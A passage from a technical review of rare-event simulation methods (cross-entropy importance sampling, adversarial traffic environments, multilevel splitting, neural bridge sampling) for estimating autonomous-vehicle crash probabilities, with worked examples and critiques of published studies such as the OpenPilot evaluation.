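5. Choose the parameters under which these weighted runs are most probable. O'Kelly and colleagues gave this fit a weight of 0.8 and the previous distribution 0.2, so that one batch could not move the sampler too far.
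6. Repeat, then draw a fresh set of runs from the best distribution found and compute p̂ from those.

(O'Kelly and colleagues' printed algorithm takes the smaller of the two thresholds in step 3, but their text requires the larger, and with the smaller one the early rounds would usually have no runs to learn from.)

The method gets its name from how it measures the distance between the sampler q and q*. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q*(x) / q(x)) over runs drawn from q*. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the average log-density that the sampler assigns to failures. Step 5 does this with the near-failures available.

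In the one-sided normal example, take ρ as 10% and let the method move only the centre of the distribution. With very large batches and no blending, it goes like this:

| Round | Centre of the sampler | Temporary threshold | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

Three rounds are enough to reach a region that the first batch would hardly ever have contained. Step 4 is the weak point because each fit uses only the dangerous runs from the previous sampler. If the early rounds happen to find one kind of failure, later rounds concentrate on it, and a second kind may never appear in those batches. A family of distributions with a single peak, such as one normal distribution, cannot centre on two separate regions even if the runs include both.

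### The 2018 experiment

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to two driving policies in their I-80 simulation: the lidar policy and the camera policy, which steered from rendered images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. They give the number of dimensions as about 500, but the quantities they list add up to 428 (404 neural-network weights and four starting conditions for each of the six cars).

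So many dimensions are dangerous for importance sampling. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, cite a lower bound on the variance per run,

variance ≥ p² × (e^D − 1)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q* and the sampler. D tends to grow in proportion to the number of variables. If each of 500 variables contributes 0.01, D is 5 and the variance is at least 147 p². If each contributes 0.04, D is 20 and the variance is at least 485 million p². Naive sampling at p = 1 in 100,000 has a variance of only about 100,000 p², so a sampler that is slightly wrong in every variable can be thousands of times worse than not using importance sampling at all.

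O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept the sampler close to P₀. They let the mean of each network weight move by no more than 0.01, kept its spread fixed, and restricted the shapes of the distributions for the starting conditions. Within those limits, the learned sampler produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling for the lidar policy, and up to 18 times as many for the camera policy. They summarise the gain as 2 to 20 times.

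That comparison leaves out the runs spent on learning. For the lidar policy, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, and the estimate took another 100,000 runs. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for naive sampling, the standard error at the strictest threshold would have been about 4.5 per million, against 8.9 with the cross-entropy method. But they were using this policy to tune the method. For the camera policy they cut the learning to 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and the gain at the strictest threshold remains when those runs are counted. However, with ρ at 1%, each round refitted more than 400 parameters to about ten runs.

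### Estimates that come out low

O'Kelly and colleagues also ran naive sampling for both policies, so the two methods' estimates can be compared. The text makes clear that the second set of results is for the camera policy, although its caption names the lidar policy. The figures are failures per million runs, with standard errors, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Policy | Threshold (seconds) | Cross-entropy | Naive | Difference, in standard errors |
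|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | +0.8 |
| Lidar | 0.15 | 66 ± 15 | 81 ± 8 | −0.9 |
| Lidar | 0.19 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,330 ± 32 | −2.5 |
| Lidar | 0.20 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,860 ± 38 | −1.5 |
| Camera | 0.22 | 59 ± 18 | 113 ± 46 | −1.1 |
| Camera | 0.23 | 130 ± 29 | 206 ± 62 | −1.1 |
| Camera | 0.24 | 190 ± 31 | 432 ± 90 | −2.5 |
| Camera | 0.25 | 452 ± 135 | 675 ± 113 | −1.3 |

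The cross-entropy estimate is lower in seven of the eight rows, and in two of them the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. We would expect this pattern if the sampler had missed some of the failures.

The table does not prove this. A run that fails at 0.14 seconds also fails at 0.20, so the rows for one policy share most of their data, and the table is closer to two separate comparisons than eight. The naive figures for the camera policy rest on only about 6, 11, 23 and 36 failures. When weights are very uneven, importance sampling tends to give many estimates that are somewhat low and a few that are much too high, even if the sampler covers every region to some extent.

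The standard errors are evidence, though, that the learning made at least one kind of failure rarer than in ordinary traffic. A failing run with weight w adds w/N to the estimate and about (w/N)² to the squared standard error. For the camera policy, loosening the threshold from 0.24 to 0.25 seconds raises the estimate by 262 per million and the standard error from 31 to 135 per million. If the published figures are right, at least one of the newly counted failures must have a weight of 3.3 or more, whereas the failures at 0.24 have a typical weight of about 0.26. A weight of 3.3 means that the sampler produced those conditions less than a third as often as ordinary traffic would.

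The same calculation for the lidar policy gives a weight of at least 1.9 for some failures between 0.19 and 0.20 seconds. This may be because O'Kelly and colleagues trained that sampler at 0.14 seconds, a score that sideswipes reach more easily than front-end crashes do. A sampler that specialises in sideswipes would be poor at counting the other crashes that a looser threshold includes. If this is the reason, the analyst should train a separate sampler for each threshold that matters.

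### Changing one driver at a time

Shuo Feng and colleagues in the Michigan group found a way around the problem of dimensions. Most crashes involve one or two vehicles and take a few seconds, so the group leaves nearly all of the simulated traffic alone and changes what one vehicle does at the moments when it could cause a crash. They call the result a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

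At every time step, the program goes through the manoeuvres open to each nearby vehicle. For each manoeuvre u in the current state s, it multiplies two probabilities:

V(u | s) = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u)

P(u | s) is how often people do this in ordinary traffic, and P(crash | s, u) is the chance that the tested car would then crash. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality. Adding up the criticalities of all the manoeuvres open to a vehicle gives its total, C(s), and the program picks the vehicle with the highest total. If that total is above a set limit, which can be zero, the vehicle's next manoeuvre comes from

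q(u | s) = ε × P(u | s) + (1 − ε) × V(u | s) / C(s)

Everyone else keeps driving naturally. The weight of the run is the product of P(u | s) / q(u | s) over the moments when the program intervened.

Suppose that the most critical vehicle nearly always holds its lane, with no risk of a crash. It brakes hard 9 times in 10,000, with a 1% chance of a crash, and cuts in once in 10,000, with a 20% chance. The criticalities are 0 for holding the lane, 9 in a million for braking hard and 20 in a million for cutting in. With ε at 0.5, importance sampling makes the vehicle cut in about 34% of the time and brake hard about 16%. A crash after a cut-in then gets a weight of 0.00029, and a run in which the vehicle holds its lane gets a weight of 2.

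The ε term is needed because the tested car's behaviour isn't known in advance. The program instead calculates P(crash | s, u) from a surrogate, a standard mathematical model of a driver. If the surrogate would avoid a crash in a manoeuvre that the real software can't handle, V is zero. Without the ε term, that manoeuvre would never occur at a critical moment, and the estimate would leave out the crashes it causes. The 2026 text of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the same weighted average but prints only ε × V(u | s) / C(s), with ε set at 3,000. Those probabilities would add up to 3,000, so the formula above follows the 2021 version.

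In 2021, Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars, one driven by conventional formulas and the other by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. They counted how many 400-metre runs it took for half the width of the confidence interval to fall to 30% of the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues used the same criterion in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), where they trained a neural network to set how likely the dangerous manoeuvres should be.

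| Test | Naive runs | Accelerated runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, highway, conventional car | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| 2021, highway, trained car | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 |
| 2023, roundabout in Germany | 8.91 million | 3,760 | about 2,370 |

Across all their 2023 tests, Feng and colleagues reported a gain of between 1,000 and 100,000 times. This is much larger than in the 2018 experiment, partly because the crashes are rarer, and naive sampling wastes more runs when the event is rarer. The highway crash rate in 2023 was about 1.6 in 10 million runs.

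The speed-up factors are approximate. When Feng and colleagues repeated the 2021 tests ten times with each of three values of ε, the average speed-up ranged from 240 to 390 for the conventional car and from 15,000 to 62,000 for the trained one. The number of runs evidently varies a lot between attempts. The test also stops once the error computed from the sample is small enough, which can happen early because no run with a large weight has come up yet.

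In the 2023 work, Feng and colleagues trained the network with a penalty for every crash, proportional to the product of two weights, one under the sampler being trained and one under the sampler that generated the run. On average this penalty equals the quantity that determines the variance of p̂, so reducing it should make the test more efficient. When the network generated its own training runs, crashes became more frequent, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. This was probably because training could reduce the penalty by making the network stop producing the crashes with the largest penalties, and later runs then contained no such crashes to correct the error. Generating the runs with a separate, fixed sampler solved the problem.

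Feng and colleagues could detect this because they had also run naive sampling at large scale. The 2023 comparison used 234 million naive runs, and the accelerated test matched them on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speeds at impact. This agreement is much better evidence of accuracy than a small reported error. At the observed rate, however, the naive runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison would reveal a sampler that missed half the crashes but not one that missed a tenth.

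Failures that the surrogate doesn't share are harder to estimate. Suppose half of a car's crashes happen because low sun blinds its camera while it follows another vehicle at an ordinary distance, and that these crashes occur in 1 run in 10 million. A surrogate that is always given the other cars' positions will assign these moments no risk, so the program leaves them at their natural frequency. On average, 90,000 runs would produce 0.009 such crashes. Although the method is unbiased, the estimate will therefore nearly always be about half the true value, with a small reported error. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their 2021 environment doesn't test perception, and suggest adding such tests by finding the few variables that affect perception most.

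### Checking an estimate

Several checks cost little. A useful one is the effective sample size, computed from the weights of the failing runs:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of failures that a naive sample would need for the same precision. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of failing runs, and if one weight is much larger than the rest, it is close to 1. In the one-sided normal example, about 5,000 failing runs have an effective size of about 1,800. In the 2018 experiment, the cross-entropy estimate for the lidar policy at 0.14 seconds has an effective size of about 5, calculated from its standard error, whereas the 1.3 million naive runs contained sixteen failures.

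The analyst should also examine the largest weights individually. For the camera policy at 0.25 seconds, one run with a weight of 3.3 supplies 15% of the estimate. A run this influential probably belongs to a group of failures that the sampler draws too rarely, and more runs near the same conditions will show how large that group is.

Neither check can detect a region that the sample missed entirely. In the two-sided normal example, the effective sample size is still 1,800 and no weight is unusual. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that standard diagnostics can miss a large error in this way.

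Repeating the whole procedure, including the learning as well as the final sampling, has a better chance of revealing missed failures. Comparing the estimates is not enough, because one attempt might centre on 4 and another on −4, and both would give the same wrong estimate of 3.2 in 100,000. The analyst can expose the problem by taking each failing run from one attempt and computing the weight it would have had in the other. An enormous weight means that the other sampler had almost no chance of generating that run, and the next sampler should then be a mixture of the two.

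A batch of naive runs can serve the same purpose. It will contain few failures at the real threshold but may contain many at a looser one, as happened for the lidar policy at 0.20 seconds. The analyst can check whether the sampler gives reasonable probability to all of them. This works only if severe failures happen in roughly the same conditions as milder ones, which is not guaranteed.

### A bound instead of an estimate

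Arief and colleagues propose computing an upper limit on p that is hard to get wrong, instead of its exact value. Their method, Deep-PrAE, starts with a batch of runs from any search method, even a poor one, and records which runs failed. It then trains a neural network to separate failing conditions from safe ones. The network will make mistakes, so the method shrinks the region classified as safe until everything left in it is safe by a geometrical argument, and treats all other conditions as failures.

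The argument assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a run fails, any run at least as extreme in every variable also fails. Suppose the variables are how hard the driver ahead brakes and for how long. If the tested car copes with braking at 6 metres per second squared for two seconds, it will also cope with braking at 5 for one and a half seconds. Every safe run therefore implies that a rectangle of milder conditions is safe. The region the method treats as failing then includes every real failure and probably some safe conditions.

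The network's boundary is made of flat pieces, so an optimisation program can find all the dominating points of that enlarged region. The method then estimates the region's probability by sampling from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each of these points. Arief and colleagues prove that the estimate rarely falls below p by more than a chosen margin, and that the number of runs needed grows only slowly as p shrinks. If the network is poorly trained, the estimate is too high but still a valid upper bound on p.

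Arief and colleagues compared Deep-PrAE with other methods on an artificial problem that has two dominating points and probabilities as small as 4 in 10²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the points, and its estimates were about 50% too low, though it usually reported a relative error below 5%. They define relative error as variance divided by the squared mean, so 5% could correspond to a standard error of 22%, but even that is too small to explain estimates that are consistently low by half. The cross-entropy method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions. Deep-PrAE gave valid bounds throughout, although its first batch of runs came from the version that had missed a point.

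In their driving test, one car followed another for 60 seconds while the driver ahead made 15 random accelerations. Naive sampling with 10,000 runs produced no crashes. Arief and colleagues estimate that Deep-PrAE could establish whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million with 1,000 runs in about 400 seconds, while naive sampling would take 3.7 months. No exact answer exists for this test, but other methods, which are also prone to underestimate, gave higher values than the single-normal version, so the researchers inferred that its estimate was too low.

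Car-following nearly satisfies the monotonicity assumption, but much of traffic doesn't. A pedestrian who walks into the road may reach the car's path after the car has passed, one who jogs may be hit, and one who sprints may get across in time. Because the danger rises and then falls as the pedestrian's speed increases, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds. Arief and colleagues suggest training a network to transform the variables until the assumption holds, but only as a possibility.

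The proof also holds only for certain base distributions. The 2020 version assumes normally distributed conditions, and the 2021 paper extends the theory to most light-tailed distributions, whose extremes become rare at least exponentially fast. The shifted power law that Chen and colleagues fitted to real accelerations is not light-tailed. Cutting it off at the hardest braking that tyres allow would make it formally light-tailed, but the sampler would then need a design suited to that shape, because a normal distribution centred on each dominating point may still cover the extremes badly.

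## Estimating the probability in stages

Importance sampling works only if the analyst can find a distribution that makes all the important failures common. Multilevel splitting starts from ordinary traffic instead and works towards the failures in steps. The analyst sets a series of falling thresholds, L₁ > L₂ > … > γ. A run that scores γ or lower has also passed all the earlier thresholds, so

p = P₀(f ≤ L₁) × P₀(f ≤ L₂ | f ≤ L₁) × … × P₀(f ≤ γ | f ≤ the threshold before γ)

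Suppose a tenth of ordinary runs have a minimum time-to-collision below 4 seconds, a tenth of those fall below 2.5, a tenth of those below 1.2, and a tenth of those below a failure threshold of 0.5. Then p is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, although each factor is 1 in 10.

Splitting, like importance sampling, dates from the 1950s. Versions that choose the thresholds during the calculation appeared in the 2000s under several names, including adaptive multilevel splitting and subset simulation, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015).

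The later factors are harder to estimate. The last one requires many runs that score below 1.2 seconds, in the proportions in which they occur in ordinary traffic. The analyst can get them by splitting, which means copying the dangerous runs already found and varying the copies. Drawing from P₀ and discarding all the safer runs would be naive Monte Carlo again.

### The adaptive algorithm

Norden and colleagues give a basic version:

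1. Draw N runs from P₀ and compute f for each.
2. Sort the runs by f and set the next threshold so that a chosen share δ, for instance the safest 10%, lies above it. If that threshold would be below γ, use γ.
3. Multiply the running estimate of p by the share of runs below the threshold, here about 90%.
4. Discard the safest 10% and replace each with a copy of a run picked at random from the rest.
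5. Move every copy several times by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).
6. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches γ.

MCMC changes a run's conditions at random, simulates the new conditions, and then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that keeps the runs in the right proportions. For a condition x with a standard normal distribution, one simple move is

x′ = √(1 − b²) × x + b × z

where z is a fresh standard normal draw and b sets the size of the step. This move leaves the normal distribution unchanged, so the algorithm only has to check that the new run still scores below the current threshold. If it doesn't, the old run stays. With a small b, the copies hardly differ from their originals, and with a large b most moves end in rejection.

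Each level multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so the number of levels is log(p) / log(0.9). That is about 87 levels for p = 1 in 10,000 and 131 for p = 1 in a million, so the event that is a hundred times rarer needs only about 50% more levels.

### What splitting saves

With 1,000 starting runs, ten moves per copy and p = 1 in 10,000, the algorithm replaces 100 runs at each of 87 levels, for a total of about 88,000 simulated runs. If every moved copy were as good as an independent draw, the relative error would be about 10%. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 1 million runs for that precision. At 1 in a million, splitting takes 132,000 runs for an error of 12%, and naive Monte Carlo would take 69 million.

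Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove the general result under the same assumption of independent draws. The estimate is unbiased, and its relative variance is about log(1/p) / N when few runs are replaced at a time, compared with 1/(N × p) for naive sampling. Each extra level also requires more runs, so the total work for a given precision grows with the square of log(p). By their formulas, with ten moves per copy, the two methods need equal work when p is roughly 3 in 1,000, and naive sampling needs less when p is higher.

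But the levels have to run one after another, so even with unlimited computers, 87 rounds of ten moves take 2.4 hours if each simulated drive lasts ten seconds and the simulator works in real time. Discarding 90% of runs at each level, which *SCARCE* (2026) describes as typical for subset simulation, takes only four levels and about five minutes for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The error with 1,000 starting runs then rises to 19%, and getting it back to 10% takes about 100,000 runs in total, so the main gain is a shorter wait.

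Some simulators allow runs to be copied without MCMC. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), on communication networks, describes saving the simulator's complete state when a run crosses a threshold, then restarting several copies from there with fresh randomness. In a traffic simulator, this suits drivers who make new random choices at every time step. It won't work if only the starting conditions are random, because every copy would then drive identically. The saved state must also include the driving software's memory, which the tester may be unable to store if the manufacturer supplies the software as a black box.

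### Failures that the chains miss

Splitting works well on the two-sided example that a single normal sampler could not handle, in which a run fails above 4 or below −4. About half the starting runs lie on each side of zero, and runs from both groups remain as the thresholds fall, so the analyst doesn't need to know in advance that there are two failure regions.

The staged method works poorly for failures that the safety measure gives no warning of. Suppose low sun at one angle blinds the camera and causes a crash in 1 run in 100,000, while at slightly different angles the car drives normally and scores a comfortable 6 seconds. The algorithm discards those neighbouring runs early because they look safe. With 1,000 starting runs, there is a 99% chance that none has the blinding angle, and small changes to the surviving runs, which involve tailgating and cutting in, will seldom produce it,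 so the estimate leaves out this kind of crash. In the other 1% of attempts, a single blinded run counts as one in a thousand, and the estimate for this crash is about 100 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every individual one is too low.

Bréhier and colleagues call their assumption of independent draws a severe limitation in practice. MCMC introduces bias and makes the runs depend on one another, and both effects vanish only as the number of moves grows. After 87 levels, the 1,000 runs descend from only about a tenth of the original ones, so if the moves are too small, the final sample contains far less variety than 1,000 independent runs would. Norden and colleagues similarly say that coverage depends on the number of samples and on how well the MCMC mixes, meaning how quickly the moves spread through all the conditions that satisfy the threshold.

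### The OpenPilot study

In December 2019, Norden and colleagues published what they called the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. The system was OpenPilot, open-source software from Comma AI that a human driver has to supervise. At the time, it was installed in more than 4,500 vehicles, which had driven over 10 million miles with it.

OpenPilot runs on a dashboard camera unit. One neural network estimates the camera's own motion, and another detects vehicles and lanes. A planner uses their output to choose a path, and a controller steers and accelerates to follow it. OpenPilot had never run in a simulator, so Norden and colleagues wrote a modified version, TestPilot, that takes its images and clock from the simulator and runs the control components in a fixed order to make experiments more repeatable. They also moved the steering and throttle control into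 the simulator, because a real OpenPilot car corrects both 100 times a second and the simulator ran at 20 steps a second.

The test took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a kilometre of highway with one bend and five other cars. X consisted of 426 numbers: 404 neural-network weights for the other drivers' behaviour, 18 starting conditions and four weather settings.

Most cars with OpenPilot used radar as well as a camera to detect vehicles, but CARLA had no radar model, and Norden and colleagues acknowledge that a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes. They also left out the driver-monitoring system, which disengages OpenPilot when the driver looks away. The rate of about 1 failure in 10,000 runs therefore applies to a camera-only car with nobody supervising it.

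They ran splitting seven times with 450 starting runs each, and gave naive Monte Carlo the same number of simulations. A separate set of about 160,000 naive runs served as the reference. For the rarest events, with a time-to-collision of 0.1 seconds or less, splitting had up to 10 times less variance than naive Monte Carlo. Naive Monte Carlo was better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000, which is reasonably close to the theoretical break-even point. If the variances come from those seven repetitions, the true gain behind the tenfold figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 24 times.

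Norden and colleagues then used the failures to train a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns normally distributed random numbers into samples from a more complicated distribution through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the analyst can compute the probability density of any sample, which importance sampling needs for its likelihood ratio. The flow generated about 1,000 times as many failures as naive sampling at the 0.1-second threshold. Its estimates had about one-hundredth the variance of naive ones, even after extra naive runs were added to match the computation used in the splitting stage.

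The flow learns only from failures that splitting has found, so it may give almost no probability to a kind of failure that splitting missed. The reference runs are a weak check on this. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, they contained about 16 failures, too few to reveal that the estimate had left out even a quarter of the crashes.

Norden and colleagues sorted the failures using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that differ most between runs. The failures fell into four groups, with those in direct sun and those in rain each divided into low and high relative speeds. Crashes were glancing at low relative speeds and violent at high ones. In one rain crash the software misidentified the lane boundaries, and in one sunlight crash it failed to detect a blue car ahead, which the vehicle hit from behind.

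The planner also contributed to the crash. Although the blinded camera left the position of the car ahead uncertain, the planner relied on a best estimate that had jumped forward, and it accelerated into the car. Its path would have been safe if the estimate had been right. Neither the camera nor the planner had failed catastrophically, which is good evidence for testing the whole system together.

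These results are for OpenPilot as it was in 2019. Later versions would need a new test to estimate their failure rate, but the comparison of sampling methods doesn't depend on the age of the software.

### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting uses hard thresholds. A run that misses one by a hundredth of a second counts for nothing, and the threshold itself gives no indication of which change in the conditions would make the run more dangerous. Sinha and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a smooth penalty in a method they call neural bridge sampling. Stage k has the density

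ρₖ(x) = p₀(x) × exp(−βₖ × max(0, f(x) − γ))

up to a constant factor. Failing runs keep their full density, and the further a run is from failure, the more its density shrinks. The strength βₖ starts at 0, which gives ordinary traffic, and rises from stage to stage. With f in seconds, a run that is 2 seconds above the threshold keeps 14% of its density when β is 1 and 0.005% when β is 5.

Because the penalty changes gradually, the algorithm can use the gradient of f to find the direction in which the safety measure falls fastest. It moves the runs by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that treats the conditions as the position of a ball on a landscape. The ground is low where conditions are both probable under P₀ and close to failure. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, computes where it rolls, and accepts or rejects the new position. These moves can go much farther than small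 random changes.

The probability again comes out as a product. Let Zₖ be the total of ρₖ over all conditions, its normalising constant. Then

p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of runs in the last stage that fail)

If the algorithm aims for a ratio of 0.3 at each stage and stops when a third of the runs fail, a probability of 1 in a million takes 11 stages. The method estimates each ratio from the runs of both neighbouring stages:

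Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ ≈ [average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over runs from stage k − 1] / [average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over runs from stage k]

This technique, bridge sampling, is accurate when the two stages overlap, meaning that they often produce similar conditions. Adding stages increases the overlap but requires more simulations. Sinha and colleagues instead train a normalizing flow at each stage to transform its runs so that they resemble a standard normal distribution. Neighbouring stages then overlap much more, and the ratio of their constants stays the same. The transformed landscape is also easier for the ball to cross. With 11 stages, 1,000 runs per stage and ten moves per run at each stage, the calculation takes 111,000 simulator calls without the flows and 133,000 with them.

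Sinha and colleagues prove a bound on the error. For large samples,

relative mean-square error ≤ 2KD / N

where K is the number of stages and D depends on the overlap. If G measures the overlap between two neighbouring stages, from 0 for none to 1 for identical distributions, D is the largest value of 1/G². With 11 stages and 1,000 runs, an overlap of 0.9 limits the relative error to about 16%, and an overlap of 0.5 to about 30%. The analyst can estimate the overlaps from the same runs. However, the proof assumes that the MCMC has mixed well, so it gives no protection against a kind of failure that the chains never reached. Sinha and colleagues also assume that P₀ is known, so the bound covers errors in the calculation and leaves out errors in the traffic model.

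One reviewer of the paper by Sinha and colleagues objected to the penalty because its slope changes abruptly at γ, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo normally requires a smooth function. The reviewer raised the paper's score but wrote, "Please don't deploy this algorithm on any safety critical procedures", and asked for a fix in the code. Sinha and colleagues argue in their appendix that the accept-or-reject step still leads to the correct distribution in the long run, because the chance of landing exactly on the kink is zero. That seems right, although the kink may make the algorithm reject more moves and so waste simulations.

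### How it compares with its rivals

Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem, and repeated each test ten times. The relative errors below are the square roots of their published mean-square errors.

| Problem | Variables | p, per million | Naive | Splitting | Bridge, no flows | Bridge with flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
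| Artificial function | 2 | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 2 | 16 | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 23 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 240 | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing car, first policy | 24 | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing car, second policy | 24 | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

None of the problems includes traffic. MountainCar is a standard exercise in which a weak car has to build up speed to leave a valley, and here its starting speed is slightly disturbed. The rocket has to land on a pad despite gusts of wind, and the racing policies use images to steer around randomly generated tracks.

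Neural bridge sampling did best on all six problems. Splitting was worse than naive sampling on MountainCar, where the failures lie in a thin, curved region that the chains have trouble following. But it did well on the rockets, which have 50 times as many variables, so the shape of the failure region evidently matters at least as much as the number of variables.

The comparison favours the new method in one respect, since it counts a simulator call as returning both f and its gradient. A gradient can take a lot of computation, and many simulators can't supply one. The racing simulator couldn't, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts f from earlier runs, and used the model's gradient. The table also omits the cross-entropy method and all other forms of parametric importance sampling, so it doesn't show which family of methods is better.

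### Newer methods

Much recent work combines the two families. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) replaces a single sampler for the whole run with a neural network that generates each random disturbance according to the current state. If a simulated pendulum leans left, for example, the network learns to push it further left. MCMC generates the training runs, and importance sampling then estimates the probability. Delecki and colleagues report more accurate estimates than their baselines on four problems. Their method resembles the Michigan group's, which intervenes in traffic only at critical moments, but it learns where to intervene and needs no surrogate driver.

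Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, train a normalizing flow on the outcomes of ordinary simulations and search for failures in the transformed space, where the outcomes are roughly normally distributed. In one test problem, a racing car must drift around a corner without spinning out of control. For this problem, they train the flow on 500,000 runs and keep about a million more for comparison. They search with the cross-entropy method and with a staged form of importance sampling that moves the samples by MCMC. They can change the definition of failure without retraining the flow. But the search draws its samples from the flow, so the estimate depends on how well the flow reproduces rare outcomes, and the training runs may contain very few of these. The search also counts an outcome as a failure only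 if it lies inside an ellipsoid drawn around known or specified failures, so it can miss kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports unusually reliable reference failure rates for a driving problem. It uses four versions of a scenario in which a tested car with noisy sensors crosses an intersection and meets one other vehicle. Three weeks of naive simulation on a computer cluster produced more than 1,000 failures in each version, so the sampling error is about 3%. The failure rates range from 757 per million runs down to 1.45 per million, and the rarest case took 707 million runs. Researchers can use these rates to detect a method that misses a tenth of the failures, which they could not do with the OpenPilot reference. However, the noise level was chosen to produce a reasonable failure rate, so the rates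 do not describe any real car.

Few tests have been done on commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. One uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequence of noise that ends in a collision. The other trains a diffusion model, a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise, to produce a varied set of failures. Both found collisions during merges and cut-ins where naive sampling found none. The searches can therefore work on a more robust planner than the usual academic ones, but finding collisions doesn't by itself give their probability.

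*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event simulation for often relying on simplified traffic models or a few coarse variables, which can make the simulation less realistic. This criticism could apply to the OpenPilot study, which used a single set of 404 weights to control all five surrounding drivers.

### Choosing a method

An analyst should first check whether naive sampling is practical. With 1,000 computers simulating in real time, the 10 million runs needed for a 10% error at p = 1 in 100,000 take little more than a day. Naive sampling also gives a reliable error estimate and has no chains that might get stuck. It soon becomes impractical for rarer events or slower simulators. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes importance sampling or splitting as essential when the simulation runs the car's actual software, because even a computing cluster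 takes a long time to do millions of these runs.

Importance sampling is the better choice when a few known variables or moments cause most of the danger. The Michigan group's gains of a thousand times or more came from changing one vehicle's behaviour for a few seconds. When there are hundreds of variables and it isn't known which ones matter or when, small errors in the sampler multiply and the likelihood ratios become unstable. Splitting is the safer starting point in such cases because it doesn't use likelihood ratios.

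It is less clear how well splitting itself works with many variables. Delecki and colleagues say that MCMC methods are generally feasible only in low-dimensional problems, unless the tester has special knowledge or a differentiable system. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests in industry, already use subset simulation and MCMC but name high dimension as a key limitation. Yet splitting achieved a gain with 426 variables in the OpenPilot study and with 100 in the rocket tests. In both cases, probably only a few combinations of variables had much effect on the outcome. A long drive in which every road user makes a new random choice at each step is likely to be harder. Samplers that respond to the current state, or copies restarted from saved states, suit such a drive better.

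Having gradients is a reason to choose neural bridge sampling, especially when the failure region is thin or curved. A simulator built from differentiable equations can provide them, but one that renders camera images usually can't. An approximate model of f was good enough with 24 variables, but with 426 it would need many more runs to learn the gradient reliably. It would be least reliable where f changes abruptly, as it does when a camera is blinded.

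Norden and colleagues' combination of methods is a sensible default for a black-box car in a simulator without gradients. It finds failures by splitting, trains a flow on them, and uses importance sampling for the final estimate. The splitting stage is worth repeating several times from fresh starting runs, pooling the failures before training the flow. If the third or fourth repetition still finds a new kind of crash, the estimate is probably too low, and the next simulations should be used for more starting runs.

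## How errors in the base distribution and the simulator change the result

An efficient sampler can still return a failure probability that is wrong by a factor of ten. There may have been too few runs, the simulated traffic may differ from real traffic, or the simulated car and its sensors may behave unlike the real ones. If P₀ again stands for real traffic, Q for the distribution learned from data, and p̂ for the computed estimate, the total error is

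p̂ − p(P₀, road) = [p̂ − p(Q, simulator)] + [p(Q, simulator) − p(P₀, simulator)] + [p(P₀, simulator) − p(P₀, road)]

The three brackets are the sampling, traffic and simulator errors. Only the sampling error shrinks when the analyst adds runs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, likewise warns that repeating simulations does not remove systematic modelling errors.

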